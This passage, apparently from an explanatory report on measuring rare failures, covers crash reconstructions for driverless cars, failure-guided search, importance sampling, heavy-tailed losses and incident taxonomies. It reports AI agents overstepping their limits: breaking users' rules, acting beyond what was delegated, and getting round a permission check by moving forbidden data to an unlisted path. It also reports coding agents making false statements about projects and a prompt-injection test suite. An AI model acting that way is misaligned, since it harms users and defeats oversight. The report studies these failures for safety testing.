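In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also reports that the software tested was the version then on the road.

The perfect score for initiators is unsurprising. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic, and software that follows the rules of the road does none of this when it works properly. The responder results are more informative, because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake. Of the 32 crashes it avoided in that role, 20 required no hard braking or swerving.

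The comparison with humans is also lopsided, because the set contains only cases where people failed. It leaves out situations that people handle safely and the software does not, such as the aftermath of the Cruise taxi's collision in San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless car may cause crashes in ways that humans don't. They also note that police records don't establish every speed and position, that the simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic, and that the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. Some of the junction crashes were avoided so narrowly that small changes could have led to a collision.

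### What followed in driving

Many of the original drivers were drunk, and others may have been distracted, so outperforming them is a weak test. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. Of the 16 Chandler cases that needed emergency action and could have been avoided, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. That difference is small. The model driver also starts at whatever speed Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers braking and swerving but not whether the car was already going too fast.

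That question came up in January 2026, when a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) says the company reported that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. NHTSA decided to examine whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school. If Waymo's model again started from the taxi's own speed, it can't show whether a careful driver would have been going slower.

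Reconstructed crashes also became part of larger test collections. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's engineers checked the collection's coverage by comparing it with simulated collisions from moments when a test driver had taken over. The driverless-truck company Aurora rebuilt fatal truck crashes on its route between Dallas and Houston. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) reports that Aurora's software would have prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have been the initiator, but gives no figure for those in which it could have been the responder. Aurora also varied the vehicles' speeds and positions, which helps show whether a success depends on one exact reconstruction.

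Researchers have since automated much of the work. *CrashAgent* (2025) turns NHTSA's written crash reports into simulations and creates variants of them. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also grades how close each run came to a collision, so that near misses are scored differently from uneventful drives.

*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) says it is unclear whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. One weakness is the behaviour of the other driver. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that drivers in real crashes mostly brake as the collision approaches, while drivers in two earlier scenario generators mostly accelerated. A car that passes a test built that way has shown that it can avoid a driver who accelerates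 into it, which is not the usual situation on the road.

### When there are too few incidents

Incident reports can also be too scarce to fill a test collection. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether video-generating models, which robot developers use as simulators, show the harm that follows a dangerous action. They built 909 tests for robots in homes, laboratories and factories from 350 "risk memories", short records of a hazard, its consequence and how to prevent it. Only 42 of the 350 memories (12%) came from incident reports, and the rest came from standards and safety guidance.

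Lai and colleagues turn safety guidance into tests by creating scenes in which a robot breaks a rule, for example by using water on burning magnesium. These tests cover dangers that seldom appear in incident reports. But the rules contain no data on how often people break them or how often harm follows, so the researchers do not count these cases as observed accidents.

A robot that drops frozen food into hot oil could pass a test in such a simulator because the simulator leaves out the fire. The best system, Veo 3.1, showed the right scene, action and consequence in 13.3% of the tests, even when the researchers kept the best of eight videos. When it got the scene and action right, it showed the documented consequence in only 23.5% of cases. Four of the six systems never showed the full sequence. Some videos may have ended before the consequence appeared.

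### What a pass rate leaves out

Tests built from incidents measure known failures, which tests built from imagined attacks can miss. Kumar and colleagues compared their Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 tests for language-model agents. Each test pairs one of 17 tools that a user might rely on with one of 62 attacks, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the tool's output. The tests correspond to three of the registry's 12 types of system, and none covers an agent that fails without an attacker. The registry holds 92 such failures, 87 of which did real harm.

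Many of the 92 incidents involve physical machines, which InjecAgent was never meant to test. In 38 of the 92, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 34 of those did real harm. Even this smaller number leaves a serious gap in InjecAgent's coverage, which can hide harm that occurs without an attacker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with planted instructions, but did so in 26% of sessions without an attacker. Of the 72 incidents in their collection that harmed somebody in real use, 62 had no attacker.

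Developers can also tune an agent to a fixed set of tests, deliberately or not. Scanlon and colleagues warned of this in 2021, because 72 crashes are few enough to design around. ROGUE-AI's results for added safeguards show that a fix can be narrow. With checks on what its tools were allowed to do, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 5 of 144 sessions. When the testers kept the harmful action but changed its form, for example by moving forbidden data to a path that the check did not list, the agent caused harm in 30 of 69 sessions. A developer can guard against such tuning by holding some incidents back, or by testing on incidents that happened after the agent's training ended. Testing for incidents that nobody has reported requires a search for new failures, and the search method can be learned from the record.

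A pass rate alone does not determine how often an agent will fail in use, which also depends on how often the hazard occurs. If an agent causes harm in 30% of sessions with a certain hazard, it causes that harm about 3 times in 100,000 tasks when the hazard is present in one task in 10,000, and about 300 times when it is present in one task in 100. ROGUE-AI picks incidents to cover many kinds of failure, so a kind with one known incident can count half as much as a kind with 27.

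Even the safety ranking of two agents can depend on what they are used for. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 7% of sessions with planted instructions and in none of the sessions that tested whether it would break a user's explicit rule. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0% and 23%. On these results, Sonnet would be the safer choice for reading email from strangers, and GPT-5.6-luna for working under a code freeze, although their overall harm rates were almost the same, at 19% and 18%.

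## Learning from past failures where an agent will fail next

Rebuilt incidents show whether an agent repeats a known mistake. To find mistakes that nobody has reported, testers can train a failure predictor on the agent's record and then run the agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk. The main obstacle is that a good agent's record contains very few failures to learn from.

### Why rare failures teach a learner so little

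Training improves a neural network in small steps. Each step calculates which way to adjust the network for each example in a batch (the gradient), then adjusts it in the average direction. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) consider the case where only a few examples matter for safety. The gradients of all the other examples average out to zero, so they add noise but no signal.

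Suppose that one example in a million is critical and always pulls the network by +1, while every other example pulls it by +1 or −1 at random. The true average pull is one millionth. In a batch of a million examples, the random pulls leave a typical error of 1 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.001, a thousand times the true average. Reducing the error to the size of that average would take a trillion examples. If the procedure counted every ordinary example as zero, a million examples would be enough.

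Liu and Feng prove a general version of this result. If a share ρ of the examples is critical, and gradients are about as large in critical examples as in ordinary ones, then zeroing the ordinary examples divides the variance by at least 1/ρ without changing the expected gradient.

The hard part is deciding which examples are critical. According to Liu and Feng, the learner needs crashes and also near misses, in which the car did something that avoided a crash. Even in a recording that ends in a crash, most of the moments before the dangerous manoeuvre are ordinary.

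### Borrowing failures from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues, who trained their predictor on earlier versions of the agent, illustrate why this can work with a simple case in which

chance of failure = difficulty of the situation × weakness of the agent.

If an early version of the humanoid falls 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many falls from which to learn which starting postures are difficult. The predictor may badly misjudge how often the final version falls, but this doesn't harm the search, which only needs the postures ranked by difficulty.

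The search program samples 10,000 starting postures from their natural distribution, runs the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeats this with new postures until the humanoid falls. Choosing postures this way takes extra computing time, but the search needs far fewer runs.

The researchers also tested the method on a learned driver in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Here the situation was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and a failure was any collision with a wall. They evaluated five agents in each setting.

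| Median result | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure at random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs to find a failure with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Saving | 3,100 times | 198 times |

The savings are medians of the five agents' individual ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the rows above. The saving in time is smaller because training the predictor and choosing the postures also take time. For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a fall. The guided search took 70 minutes of training and then 6 minutes of searching, which made it about 61 times faster overall.

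Uesato and colleagues also reran the situations in which the agent had failed during training, which is close to using old incidents as tests. For the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, while random testing took eleven times as many. But one of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of the postures that had made it fall in training, although it still fell from others. In driving, none of the old failures recurred. Very few of them were on tracks that could occur in the test, because the developers had trained the driver on tracks with sharper turns. An agent can therefore pass every test built from its past failures and still fail in other situations.

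### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in use, so its raw failure count says nothing about the true rate. Importance sampling corrects for this with weights like those in off-policy evaluation, applied to situations instead of actions. Let p(x) be the natural frequency of situation x and q(x) its frequency in the test. Let C be 1 if a run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Over n runs, the estimate is

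failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of (w × C), where w = p(x) ÷ q(x).

The expected value of this estimate is the true failure rate for any choice of q that leaves out no situation in which the agent can fail. The choice of q does affect the variance. If f(x) is the chance of failure in situation x, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)² × f(x) ÷ q(x) over all situations, which is smallest when

q(x) = p(x) × √f(x) ÷ Z,

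where Z is the average of √f over natural situations. Nobody knows f exactly, so the tester uses the predictor's output instead. In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a situation at its natural frequency.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent in the situation that was kept.
4. If the agent fails, add 1 ÷ √f(x) to a running total.
5. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by Z.

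A situation with a predicted failure chance of 1% is kept 10% of the time, and one with a predicted failure chance of one in a million is kept 0.1% of the time. If every prediction is ten times too high, Z and √f(x) rise by the same factor, so the weights stay the same.

This procedure needed 15,000 runs of the humanoid to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, it needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. These reductions, about 34-fold and 15-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure.

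A developer can also use the estimates to choose among versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. Random testing produced no falls for 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs in total, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

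### A hazard that the predictor misses

Suppose a delivery robot meets ice on 0.1% of its trips and falls on 1% of those (the numbers are invented). Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one fall in 100,000 trips. A predictor trained on earlier versions has learned that ice is dangerous, so the engineers put ice on half of their test trips. The robot now falls about once in 200 trips. Each fall on ice gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, which restores the true rate:

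(1/200) × 0.002 = 1/100,000.

A test of 20,000 trips would contain about 100 falls, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Without the extra ice, the engineers would need 10 million trips to see as many.

Now suppose the robot also comes across an open manhole once in 100,000 trips and always falls in. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000. The earlier versions never came across an open manhole, so the predictor treats one as ordinary ground. Open manholes therefore appear only in the half of the test without added ice, at their natural rate of one in 100,000 trips.

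| | Ice | Open manhole |
|---|---|---|
| Share of natural trips | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Chance of a fall | 1% | 100% |
| Falls per 100,000 natural trips | 1 | 1 |
| Share of test trips | 50% | 0.0005% |
| Weight of a fall | 0.002 | 2 |
| Expected falls in 20,000 test trips | 100 | 0.1 |

About 90% of such tests contain no manhole. They give a rate of about one in 100,000, half the true risk, with an apparent error of only 20%. Most of the others contain one manhole, whose large weight raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any of them is close to the true risk.

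With a perfect predictor, the square-root rule would put 91% of the test trips on ice and 9% on manholes, although both hazards cause the same number of falls in use. Ice gets more trips because the robot falls on it only some of the time, and measuring how often takes many trips. A few trips would be enough for manholes, since the robot falls into every one.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that underestimates the risk of some situations will often produce an estimate that is too low. They point to some protections. Training on weaker agents tends to make the predictor too pessimistic, and the humanoid's predictor gives higher failure probabilities to postures unlike those in its training data. A tester can also run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random result if those tests find several failures. Random tests would probably not have helped the delivery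 robot's engineers, however, because 20,000 ordinary trips have only an 18% chance of including a manhole.

The researchers had good evidence that their estimates missed little, because they checked the humanoid's failure rate with 20 million random runs. A company that could run an equivalent check on real streets would not need importance sampling, because the check itself would measure the failure rate.

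### An upper bound in place of an estimate

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that a low estimate of this kind can look reliable. In its example, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity X rises above γ or falls below −kγ, and the tester samples only around γ. With a realistic number of runs, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper failures alone, with a small apparent error.

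Suppose γ is 4. If the lower failures begin at −4, the estimate is half the true probability. If they begin at −3.6, the estimate is a sixth of the true probability, because the missed failures are more common than those the tester found.

The same problem appeared in an experiment with two separate failure regions. A standard method that adjusts its sampling towards the failures it has already found converged on only one region. It underestimated the risk by about 50% while its apparent error was mostly below 5%, and more runs of the same kind would have made the wrong estimate look more certain.

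Arief and colleagues address this by calculating an upper bound on the failure probability. They assume that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme situation does too. For instance, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain strength, it also crashes when that vehicle brakes harder. Under this assumption, a safe run in one situation implies that every situation milder in all respects is also safe.

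The method first collects safe and failed runs, and counts a situation as safe only if some safe run clears it. It counts all other situations as failures, including untested ones. A neural network then draws a smoother boundary around the safe region, and the method tightens this boundary until it encloses only cleared situations. Finally, an optimisation program finds the most likely situation in each part of the presumed failure region, and the sampler concentrates on all of these situations instead of only one.

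The presumed failure region contains every real failure, so its estimated probability cannot be lower than the true probability of failure, apart from sampling error, but it may be higher. In one experiment, on a random walk that fails if it climbs above a set level, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

The researchers also simulated a car following another vehicle for a minute while the lead vehicle changed its acceleration every four seconds. Random testing produced no crashes. The new method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for random testing. But the following car used a standard handwritten formula, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on a learned driver.

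The assumption about extreme situations is also a serious restriction. It is plausible for braking, but a coding agent's tasks have no comparable order. A longer or more complicated task may be safer than a short one if the short one involves a live database. Arief and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold where the assumption fails, and suggest that one might be able to learn a different description of the situations in which it does hold.

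### Training traffic to cause crashes

A whole drive is much harder to sample than a starting posture, because dozens of other road users can each do something different at any moment. The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier driving tests of this kind covered only short scenes with few vehicles, as Liu and Feng note.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete deep-learning driving system in simulated highway traffic. They modelled the other drivers on recordings of real ones and adjusted the sampling in stages towards more dangerous traffic. This was 2 to 20 times faster than random testing, which is useful but far less than the speedup needed for failures as rare as fatal crashes.

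In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the argument about noisy gradients and reduced the amount of testing needed by much more. They trained the simulated cars around the tested vehicle. These cars usually drive like ordinary traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. Feng and colleagues then weight the results to correct for how much more often such moves occur in the test than in normal traffic.

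To train these cars, the researchers deleted the moments when no crash was possible within a short time, such as a second, and joined up the rest. In a preliminary experiment where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A learner trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary learner trained on all the data made no progress.

In the main simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the trained traffic and 190 million in normal traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in normal traffic. The number of tests didn't fall by as much because crashes in the trained traffic have unequal weights, so it took about 290 of them to give the same precision as about 30 in normal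 traffic.

An early variant of the method repeated the delivery robot's problem. The trained traffic collected its own training data, and crashes became more frequent during training. This looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. According to the paper's theory, the training data should come mostly from moves that the current traffic rarely makes, but traffic that collects its own data mostly records the moves it makes often. The researchers fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that never changed. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic.

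Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and report that their method reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 across their experiments. All of these results depend on a model of normal traffic. If that model contains no pedestrians thrown into the car's path by another driver, as happened in the Cruise crash, the test assigns such crashes a probability of zero, and reweighting the results cannot correct that error.

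Michigan Engineering (2023) quotes Feng as saying that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. Each field would need its own model of normal operation, with realistic frequencies. Testers also need realistic frequencies to estimate a failure rate from generated driving scenes. CrashAgent and similar programs can produce any number of dangerous scenes from crash reports, but each scene's natural frequency p(x) is unknown, so testers cannot weight the crashes that occur in it.

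Developers can still use dangerous scenes for training, where exact frequencies matter less. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains driving agents against adversarial traffic to prepare them for rare situations. Uesato and colleagues cut their driving agent's failure rate about twentyfold by training it on sharper turns. However, the old failure predictor was built for the agent as it was before such training, so the developer has to check that it still finds the retrained agent's failures.

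### Whether one error predicts the next

The methods described so far predict failure from the situation at the start of a run. A software agent also produces a record as it works through a long task, and a supervisor may want to use that record to judge whether a recent mistake makes another more likely. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then misread the effects of that edit.

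In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in AgentLogs, a collection of logs from GitHub's coding agents. In 163 sessions from five software projects, they found 161 decisions that contained an error. In 50 of these the agent tried something invalid, and in 111 it made a false statement about the project. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right location. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already seen that step in the code.

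The researchers compared two models of when errors occur. One uses only the project, the language model behind the agent and the time since the session began. The other, a Hawkes model, adds the agent's recent errors:

error rate now = baseline rate + sum over past errors of (weight × e^(−time since the error ÷ s)).

The model combines four values of s, from 0.8 to 3.2 minutes. Even at 3.2 minutes, only about 4% of an error's effect remains after ten minutes.

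Yan and colleagues fitted both models to earlier tasks and tested them on the latest 40% (78 sessions with 52 errors). The Hawkes model predicted the timing and type of these errors better. Its log-likelihood was 15.3 units higher (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2), which means a likelihood about 34% higher per error. For timing alone, the gain was 10.0 units, or a likelihood about 21% higher per error.

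This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed an earlier error in the same session, and those 23 came from eight sessions. In one of the five projects, the error history made predictions slightly worse. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had already examined the data and tried other settings. On an earlier split with only 20 test errors, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.5 to 14.4, which includes zero.

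Idle time could also explain part of the gain. The sessions lasted about six days on average from creation to completion, including idle periods. An agent can make errors only while it is working, so an error two minutes ago suggests that the agent is active now. Errors would therefore cluster even if none led to another. Yan and colleagues mention changes in activity and differences in task difficulty as possible causes of clustering.

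The other dataset, ODCV-Bench, counts decisions instead of minutes, which avoids the problem of idle time. It contains 950 runs in which 12 language models worked on tasks with conflicting goals. Of 9,017 decisions, 270 contained a technical failure, such as a command with a required part missing. Error history again improved the predictions, by 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0), or about 15% per failure. The comparison accounted for the model and the task, but a run can still go badly from the start for reasons the data do not show. In that case, recent errors would help predict later ones without causing them.

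A supervisor could use such a warning to decide when to check an agent's work more closely, if somebody notices the errors in time. Yan and colleagues labelled the errors in their data afterwards, sometimes using evidence that appeared only later in the log. Most of these errors were also minor, and neither dataset shows whether a wrong file path or a malformed command makes the agent more likely to delete a live database.

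## Judging how much of the risk lies beyond the record

Failure predictors and rebuilt incidents both start from failures that somebody recorded, and the worst events may not be among them. A catastrophe can be missing from a coding agent's record for three reasons:

- Too little exposure: the agent destroys a database and its backup once in 10 million tasks, and its owner has run only a million.
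- A heavy tail: the agent has caused 100 outages, but the next one could cost more than all of them together.
- A new kind of failure: the agent does harm in a way that nobody has seen before.

Operating an agent for longer eventually makes up for a lack of exposure. Until then, the 3/n bound gives the highest rate that fits a clean record, but a best estimate also requires an assumption about which rates were likely before the record began. The insurance analyst Markus Gesmann gives an example in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). When insurers first considered cover for mid-air collisions between airliners, none had happened. A simple Bayesian model put the chance at about 14% a year. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths, or 18% a year.

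Luck may explain much of why the estimate looks good. After five years without an event, Laplace's rule of succession, (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2), gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance of one in the next year. Because the rule uses only the numbers of events and years, it gives the same answer for a mid-air collision as for a meteorite hitting an airliner.

### Losses with a heavy tail

Suppose that each of an agent's failures costs at least $1,000, and that the chance of a failure costing more than x thousand dollars is x^(−α), with α = 1.2. This is a Pareto distribution, and a lower exponent α means a heavier tail. The true average loss is

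α ÷ (α − 1) = 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6, or $6,000.

The typical largest loss in a record of n failures is the amount that one failure in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α). For 100 failures, that is about $46,000. Failures that cost more than x contribute a share x^(1 − α) of the expected loss, so the share from failures larger than the typical largest is

n^(−(α − 1)/α) = 100^(−1/6) ≈ 46%.

Under an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the same share is (1 + ln n) ÷ n.

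| Failures in the record | Share beyond the typical largest, Pareto | Share beyond the typical largest, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.0015% |

A record of 100 failures covers nearly all of the risk if losses follow the exponential distribution, but with the Pareto distribution, even ten times as many failures reduce the share of risk missing from the record by only about a third. The missing share is sensitive to the Pareto exponent. After 100 failures, it is 10% if the exponent is 2 and 66% if the exponent is 1.1.

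The average of past losses is therefore usually too low. A record of 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none above $46,000, and when it contains none, the average loss is about $3,250, little more than half the true figure. A few records contain an enormous loss and overshoot, so the estimate is correct on average across many records. But in a long record with an exponent of 1.2, the average falls short of the true value about five times in six.

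Individual failures are just as misleading, since 88% of them do less damage than the true average. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives a figure of over 90% for an exponent of 1.15. Someone who has dealt with a dozen such failures will probably judge correctly that the typical one does little damage, but badly underestimate how much damage the agent will do.

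Real losses have an upper limit, but large failures may still carry much of the risk. If no failure of this agent can cost more than $10 million, failures above $46,000 still account for 38% of the expected loss.

Wars are the best-known example of such a tail. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that, at the lower thresholds, the average number of casualties calculated from the fitted tail is almost three times the average in past wars. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the ratio between 3 and 4, and finds that 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 victims had fewer victims than the calculated average.

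These ratios are rough. The fitted exponent for wars is about 0.53, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average, so any average depends on how the analyst limits the largest possible war. For conflicts above 10,000 victims, one method gives an average of 31 million and another gives 19 million. A simple average of the data gives only 9 million, which seems too low, though it is much less clear by how much.

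### How banks tried to model the tail

Banks spent years trying to turn a heavy-tailed loss record into a single number, the amount of capital they must hold as a cushion against operational risk. This risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, including rogue trading, fraud and lawsuits. The international Basel II rules let banks calculate the amount with their own models, under the Advanced Measurement Approach, and US regulators required large banks to do so.

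*Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014) describes how banks modelled their operational losses. A bank fitted one distribution to the number of losses per year, usually a Poisson distribution, and another to their size. It then simulated many years and set its capital at the annual loss that only one year in 1,000 would exceed. Many banks based this estimate on no more than 10 or 15 years of data.

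A simplified version shows why this was so unstable. Suppose a bank has 100 losses above $1 million in ten years, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2 fits them best. The bank has ten such losses a year, so the once-in-1,000-years loss is the size that one loss in 10,000 exceeds:

10,000^(1/1.2) ≈ 2,150, or about $2.2 billion.

The 95% interval for an exponent fitted to 100 losses is roughly 0.96 to 1.44. The estimate is $14 billion at the low end of that interval and $0.6 billion at the high end. If the bank adds one $10 billion loss to its data and refits the exponent, the best estimate more than doubles, to $4.7 billion.

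Ames and colleagues show the same problem in disguised data from a real US bank, which fitted required capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion almost equally well. Most of the information about the tail came from the extreme values, which statisticians often remove to make a model stable.

Banks could enlarge their records by pooling them. The largest pool held about 350,000 losses from 65 firms. To protect its members, it removed the descriptions of what had happened, leaving little more than the region, the line of business and the type of event. Other banks' penalties for rigging the LIBOR interest rate could therefore drive the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped set the rate, and that bank had no way to show that those losses were irrelevant. Anyone who pools incident data on agents must likewise choose between protecting contributors' anonymity and keeping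 the details needed to judge which incidents are relevant.

The models also assumed that losses were independent, but after the 2008 financial crisis, poor mortgage lending led to successive waves of related legal claims.

The critique came from people with a stake in the outcome. Two of its three authors worked for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy, and the third was supported by a consulting relationship with the bank State Street. But regulators reached a similar conclusion. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the internal models because they were complex and their results were hard to compare. The Committee's announcement (2016) added a criticism one would not expect from the industry, that the models had left some banks with too little capital.

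The committee proposed replacing the models with one formula for all banks, based on their financial statements and their own past losses. The United States is only now following, with a March 2026 proposal that would end the internal-model approaches for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The new requirement would depend on a bank's volume of business, with reductions for some less risky activities (Federal Reserve, 2026). Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that the Fed's head of supervision expected a final vote in December.

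A formula of this kind is stable because it barely estimates the tail. Two banks with the same business get much the same requirement even if one has far better controls. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, doubted that a complex standard formula could measure operational risk accurately either, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to base safeguards on how much the agent can access, such as the number of live databases its credentials open, instead of on a fitted once-in-1,000-years loss.

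### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Both the heavy-tailed agent and the banks had at least recorded some failures of the relevant kind. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more worried about kinds that are missing entirely. In a thought experiment, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines that a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. He compares two ways in which this could come about:

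| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen in the test | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Far more than a million, with luck | 1.01 million |

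Both cars have the same failure rate, so the engineers cannot tell from the rate which situation they are in. Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare kinds of surprise. This differs from a heavy tail of losses, because the surprises could all be equally harmful.

The surprises can involve ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a pedestrian with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. The training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but may not contain both of these situations.

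The two cars can be told apart by how often each kind recurs. The Good–Turing estimate, which came out of wartime work on the Enigma cipher according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), uses exactly this information:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen once ÷ number of incidents.

If a record of 200 incidents contains 30 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. This is because an incident removed at random from the record has a 15% chance of being of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199.

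In Koopman's example, the estimate is close to 0% for the car with 100 kinds, because hardly any kind appears only once. For the car with 100,000 kinds, it is about 99%.

This assumes that nobody repairs anything during the test. If engineers fix each fault perfectly as soon as it appears, no kind can appear twice. The first car's record would then contain 100 kinds, each seen once, and the formula would give 100% even though no faults remained. In a record with repairs, the analyst should also check whether new kinds keep appearing at the same pace.

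When the record is small, one observation can change the estimate a lot. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example of 15 answers from a language model to one question. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 15 = 20%. If four meanings appeared once, it would be 27%, and if only two did, 13%. The researchers also consider a related formula for the number of new kinds in a future sample, which becomes unstable once that sample is larger than the original, so a record of 200 incidents could support a forecast for the next 200 but not for the next 2,000.

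Even with a large record, the estimate can be poor when the true chance is tiny. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the estimate's relative error does not always shrink as the record grows, though it does shrink for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The method is therefore better at confirming that much is missing from the record than at showing that almost nothing is.

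The Good–Turing estimate also covers only incidents that reach the record. A kind of failure that nobody detects or reports can recur indefinitely without affecting the estimate. Nor does a 15% chance of a new kind of incident indicate how severe it would be.

### How finely to divide the kinds

The 15% estimate depends on how the analyst sorts incidents into kinds. It would be zero if the analyst grouped the same 200 incidents into ten broad categories with at least two incidents each, and it could be 100% if every distinct command counted as its own kind.

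A taxonomy from November 2026 shows the effect of broad categories. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 ways that interaction between people and agents fails. To check what their search had missed, they sampled 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 more relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the 12 categories, and they concluded that the taxonomy was saturated.

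None of the 23 incidents needed a new category, but the 95% upper limit on the chance that another incident would need one is about 12%. The 23 came from the same two databases as the rest, so they passed through the same reporting filters. The result is good evidence that the 12 categories cover what those databases contain, but much weaker evidence that they cover failures that have not yet happened.

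It doesn't contradict Koopman either. One of the 12 categories is "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. This category could include both an agent that reads the wrong calendar and one that shuts down a hospital's network. An analyst could correctly predict that the next failure will be a boundary violation and still not know what the agent will do.

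How finely to categorize incidents depends on the decision. For choosing tests, two incidents should count as the same kind only if the same repair would have prevented both, which usually means many narrow categories. Broad categories are more useful for choosing general safeguards. For example, a way to undo an agent's actions can limit the damage from boundary violations that nobody has imagined, provided those actions are reversible.

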